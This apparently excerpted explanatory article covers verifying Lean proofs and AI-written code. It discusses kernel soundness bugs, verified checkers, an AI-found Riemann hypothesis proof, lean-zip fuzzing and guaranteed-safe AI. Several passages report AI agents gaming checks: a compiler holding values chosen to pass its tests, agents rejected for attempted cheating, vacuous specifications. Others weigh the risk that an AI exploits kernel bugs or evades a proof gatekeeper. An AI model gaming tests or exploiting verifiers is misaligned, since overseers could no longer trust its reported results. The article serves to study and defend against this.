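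Comparator, which also checks submissions to the Palomar registry, needs a challenge file that the user can trust. It builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data and checks the data outside the sandbox, where the author's code cannot interfere. It also compares the solution with the challenge, runs every chosen kernel and rejects any axiom that is not on a permitted list. These checks did not stop the Collatz bug, because the exported data still contained the bad definition. Nanoda was optional at the time, and the sample configuration on Reservoir has it switched off. After the incident, the Lean FRO made Nanoda the default in Comparator's online version.

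The axiom check matters because Lean can prove a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how this can fail. The security company was testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a bug in the function that extracts part of a string. If a program requested one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and that contradiction was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few more lines, with the editor showing its usual check marks.

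The kernel had worked correctly in this case. Every proof that trusts compiled code depends on an extra axiom, and `#print axioms` listed that axiom for the false disproof, next to the three standard ones. Comparator cannot check such proofs. The Lean team merged a fix for the function's memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

In October 2026, Lean 4.35.0 added a simpler command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option adds four more checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

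The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, ranks many more checkers. It had five in February 2026, according to Breitner's update in the Zulip Chat Archive, and 36 by December, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and the tests now include the Collatz exploit. Accepting an invalid proof lowers a checker's ranking more than any other mistake.

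### A checker with its own proof

A test suite covers only the mistakes somebody has thought of. Soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer "did not even consider the error condition", as Carneiro wrote in *Lean4Lean* (2024). The alternative is to prove that a checker can never accept a false theorem. Carneiro has spent years working toward such a proof for lean4lean, but in the summer of 2026 it did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

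Breitner didn't want to wait. On July 30, while on leave before the birth of his first child, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use set theory to justify each step it took (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then tried con-leche, a new checker in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner.

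"Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each term of the type as a member of that set. The type of natural numbers becomes the set {0, 1, 2, …}. `False` has no proofs, so it becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to interpret that proof as a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The result applies to every proof anyone might submit, and it rules out both programming mistakes and flaws in the logic con-leche implements.

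It still assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians rely on set theory anyway.

The official kernel also has to have checked con-leche's proof correctly, which looks circular given that kernel's record. But for the kernel to wrongly accept the proof, the proof would in practice have to exploit an unknown kernel bug while looking like an ordinary argument. Other checkers can examine the proof too, since the Arena uses the con-leche project as one of its tests, and nanoda accepts it.

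The remaining risk is in the compiler and runtime. Claude's proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces, along with a runtime that handles memory and large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. If a bug in Lean's compiler made con-leche accept a false proof, con-ron would accept it too only if Rust's compiler had a matching bug, which is very unlikely.

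Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Its weakness is coverage. In the Arena, con-leche and con-ron have given no wrong answers, but each declined nine of the 247 tests, mostly valid proofs.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page announcement but no paper, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

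Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof that experts accepted when the agents formalized it. The Collatz disproof had no such proof behind it, and nobody could read the code in a day. One worry was that an AI might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner calls that concern theoretical, because he has not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. His experience is reassuring but limited. Training that rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts would also reward an exploit, and an exploit that turned up during a company's private training runs might never become public.

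The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT spent the day of the release running checks with Claude Code. He published the results, with the exported proof, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Checker | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|
| nanoda | accepted the full export in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
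| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | declined, because they did not support one inductive type in the proof |

The official kernel had already accepted the compiled modules one at a time but was still checking the export that evening. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted the export. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file.

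Checking the statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The communities concluded that the proof passed all four tests in Buzzard's Xena post, which had appeared nine days earlier.

The episode is also a good answer to Paulson's remark about the spare car. The exported proof is more than 61 gigabytes, but anyone with a large enough machine could download it and check it with con-leche in under four minutes, without running a line of the AI's code. If Lean had discarded its proofs, outsiders would have had to rerun all 17 million lines and trust the same kernel.

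Even so, the size of the export files is becoming a problem. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on checkers that can process a project in stages, without starting again after every change.

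## A verified compression library and the case for provably safe AI

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO set Claude to work on zlib, a C library that compresses data in countless programs. With little human guidance, AI agents rewrote it in Lean as lean-zip. They ran zlib's existing tests on the new version, then proved theorems about it. With shortened names, the main theorem is:

```lean
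theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Compressing any sequence of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) at any level and then decompressing it returns exactly the original bytes.

The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the zlib format. De Moura explains that the proof relies on "fuel", a counter that caps the number of steps, and that 1 GiB was a convenient cap. He expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. Lean-zip may well work on larger inputs, but this theorem does not cover them.

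The theorem is also weaker than it looks. These two functions satisfy it for inputs of any size:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

The theorem does not rule out functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing. Ruling them out takes other theorems, or tests like the ones lean-zip passed. The theorem also does not apply to data that the compressor did not produce, such as a damaged or malicious file.

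### A weekend of fuzzing

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, used another Claude agent to attack lean-zip. He describes the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it knew the code was verified. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours, and the search found two bugs.

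One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which used the size stated in a file's header without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash. An attacker could use this to stop a service that accepts ZIP files. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the code.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this sum in 64 bits, where numbers wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. The largest possible request is n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, which gives

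24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug. A fix was pending when Gopinathan published.

Neither bug contradicts anything the agents proved. The archive code had no specification, so nothing had been proved about it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime. Lean's theorems describe ideal byte arrays, and they hold for the running program only if the runtime implements those arrays correctly in real memory.

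The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code. The proofs are only part of the reason, since ordinary Lean code checks array bounds even when nothing has been proved about it. Gopinathan compares the result to a 2011 study that found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified C compiler, but none in its verified optimization passes.

### Should AI prove its own code?

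De Moura presented lean-zip in February 2026 as evidence for a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI writes code faster than people can review it.
2. Tests are not enough, because an AI can write code that passes them without being correct.
3. AI is making proofs cheap.
4. AI should therefore prove that its code is correct.

The claim about speed was already plausible in February. De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. He also points out that human reviewers missed Heartbleed, a serious bug in the OpenSSL security library, for two years. But in a weekend, Gopinathan's AI agent found a bug that Lean's developers had missed in every version of Lean 4, so proof is not the only defense that can keep pace with AI.

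The claim about tests is also sound. The AI-written compiler contained values chosen to pass its test suite. De Moura says a proof, by contrast, "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. That is true once the statement to be proved is fixed, but the statement itself can be too easy to prove.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in Dafny, another verification language. They reran an earlier team's method for producing verified Python programs. On one standard set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs came with a proof tied to a separately stated specification, and about 95 percent had no stated requirement on their results. The method's prompts never asked for such a requirement, so these figures are weak evidence about the AI's ability, but they show that a program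 can be called verified when very little has been proved about it.

The researchers' own system rejects any program whose proof is not tied to a specification, yet 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] can then be verified, even though the right answer is 7.

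Andrews and Zhang (2026) had the same trouble in *Formalizing CPython*, where they asked AI agents to translate the standard Python interpreter into Lean, function by function, and prove something about each one. The first proofs were all valid, but a reviewing AI agent rejected more than half of the functions it checked. A typical theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least 0, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewer now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy the theorem. By that standard, the lean-zip theorem is not enough on its own.

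Specifications can also omit things every user would expect. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy a formal specification with a program that takes exponential time, because the specification sets no limit on running time.

De Moura accepts that people will have to write specifications and expects this to become the core of engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, then having the AI write a fast one and prove that both always produce the same output. This should work well for compression or sorting, but it helps less with a voting system or a medical device, where people may disagree about what the program should do. He acknowledges that specifications for such systems encode values, and argues that a public formal text at least makes those values visible.

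### How cheap proofs have become

Formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. According to Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding. Langley built a Zstandard decompressor in Lean to see whether language models could take over the proof writing, and came away optimistic. An ugly proof hardly matters as long as the statement it proves is right.

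Success rates have risen quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 produced a complete proof for only 4.9 percent of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a 2025 test of verified programming in Lean. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the Lean tasks and 82 percent of the Dafny tasks.

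A year later an Amazon team had completed nearly all the tasks in the standard tests. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a system for splitting proofs among many agents. It proved or refuted the stated claim in all 189 VERINA tasks and settled 597 of 600 tasks in an industrial collection.

The team then built a harder test from Rust programs, and the same system proved only 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It did worst on explicit contracts, proving 31 percent. An AI wrote the statements, so some of those it could not prove may be false.

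Whole projects are harder than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 multi-file Lean projects, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, met 87.3 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unfinished parts usually depended on a general fact about the whole program that the agent never found. For 14 percent of the specifications it failed, the graders rejected its answer as an attempt to cheat. More recent models would probably do better, but in these results AI had made proofs easy to produce only for small programs.

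### Lean in production

Companies that use Lean to verify existing software have to connect their proofs to code written in another language. Amazon and Microsoft have done this in different ways.

Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules, such as who may open which file. Amazon wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model, but customers use a separate program written in Rust. Amazon runs both on about 100 million random inputs every night to check that they agree, according to de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026). The Lean model is about a tenth the size of the Rust code, which makes it much easier to reason about. A bug that appears only in the Rust program could still go undetected if none of the random inputs triggered it.

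Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, more directly. Its engineers are rewriting the library in Rust and using Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean. The proofs are about a translation of the code that will run, although users still have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

Such proofs have to deal with details that ordinary mathematics ignores. Suppose a Rust function averages two 32-bit numbers by computing (a + b)/2. A 32-bit number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so if a and b are both 3 billion, their sum does not fit. In Aeneas's translation, the addition then returns a failure instead of a number. The claim that the function always returns the average is therefore false, and Lean will not accept a proof of it.

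Programmers can avoid the overflow with a trick that works on the numbers' binary digits. The tactic `bv_decide` proves that the trick is right:

```lean
theorem average_ok (a b : BitVec 32) :
    ((a &&& b) + ((a ^^^ b) >>> 1)).setWidth 33
      = (a.setWidth 33 + b.setWidth 33) >>> 1 := by
  bv_decide
```

The right side computes the average with 33 bits, which leaves room for the sum. The left side needs only 32 bits and adds the value of the bits that a and b share to half the value of the bits in which they differ. For 6 and 3, this gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is 4.5 rounded down. `bv_decide` turns the claim into a yes-or-no question about individual bits, passes it to a specialized solver and checks the solver's answer. When first released, it ran that check as compiled code, so its proofs needed the extra axiom that played a part in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

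For programs with loops, the mvcgen framework requires the user to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. When a loop adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the entries read so far. The framework then breaks the claim about the program into small logical statements, many of which grind can prove. The Lean FRO plans to improve mvcgen by February 2027 and eventually to move Aeneas onto the same underlying machinery.

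The Lean FRO's Hex project is the closest thing to de Moura's proposal in practice, since people write only the specifications. The organization says Hex's speed is already competitive with that of the best unverified software. Hex has the advantage that algebra is unusually easy to specify. Few business applications have requirements as short as those for factoring a polynomial, which are that the factors multiply to give the original and that none of them can be factored further.

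### Does proof give certainty?

Amazon also uses Cedar to control AI agents. A company can state what its agents may do, and a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore blocks anything else. Byron Cook of Amazon told Computer Weekly that "mathematical proof gives certainty that a system cannot misbehave."

Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $500. If the policy system works as proved, the agent cannot issue a refund of $501, but it can issue a hundred refunds of $500 to the same fraudster because the rule permits each one. In the same interview, Cook calls failures of this kind the scariest, since a gap in the policy authorizes something its designers never intended. Formal verification, which he argues eliminates the risk, can do so only for properties that somebody thinks to state. Lean can help prove that the rules enforce a daily limit, but a designer has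 to think of the limit first.

Cook's claim is therefore too strong, even for software. Lean-zip crashed on a malicious file although every theorem about it was true, and Cedar relies on testing to connect its production code to its proofs. A narrower claim is defensible, namely that a proof can establish with certainty that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. That is still valuable for an agent's permissions, because the rules apply regardless of how the agent was trained or what an attacker persuades it to try.

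### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about AI's effects on the world as well. In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro proposed controlling powerful AI by requiring proofs of safety. Omohundro explains the mechanism in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. A "gatekeeper" stands between the AI and the world. The AI can reason in any way, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that it meets a specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the action if the check fails.

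In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests a variation in which nobody deploys the most powerful neural networks. Instead, people would use them to discover new algorithms and write those algorithms as verified software. Tegmark argues that if a scientist invents a better way to fly a rocket, we ask for the code rather than put the scientist at the controls.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework with three parts:

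- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. World models range from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want, which nobody expects soon.

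Lean could perform much of the verification. People could write the world model and the specification as Lean definitions, and the AI would have to supply a proof accepted by Lean's kernel. An AI trying to get past the gatekeeper might look for kernel bugs, so the verified checkers built after the Collatz incident would be very important. But Lean cannot prove that a world model is accurate, and most of the criticism concerns the model and the specification.

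### What the critics doubt

There is no agreed formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the word is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world. They propose narrower specifications for particular uses, such as rules of the road for a self-driving car.

Omohundro takes a similar approach to machines that synthesize DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and a proof would establish that the machine can make nothing else. That seems achievable, but the difficult judgment of which sequences are safe is left to the board rather than the gatekeeper, and the machine can't produce a new medicine until people have approved its sequence.

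Another objection is that any model of the world will be wrong somewhere. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to critics including Andrew Dickson, who published an essay on the limits of formal verification that year. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If engineers know only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, they can prove that the machine is safe at every temperature below 50. Experts call such a model a sound overapproximation.

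Dickson also accused the approach's supporters of expecting a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the paper requires only a quantifiable risk. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same in both cases, and ε has to be measured.

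Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that anyone can build useful models of this kind and calls the whole program "vaporware". People are the hardest to model. A description of human behavior broad enough to be certain to be true would allow almost any reaction, so hardly any action that affects people would be provably safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is not fully convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover everything that might happen. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

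Critics also object that large neural networks are too complex to verify. Omohundro agrees, so the gatekeeper checks the AI's proposals and ignores its internal workings. This limits the AI to acting where somebody has written a formal specification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that developers who accepted such limits could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will solve every problem.

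The two sides agree most about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified programs but does not think it can replace work on AI safety. A commenter on Ammann's post replied that AI companies' computers are too insecure to stop a determined government from stealing their models. Verified software could make such theft harder without requiring a formal definition of harm or a model of human behavior.
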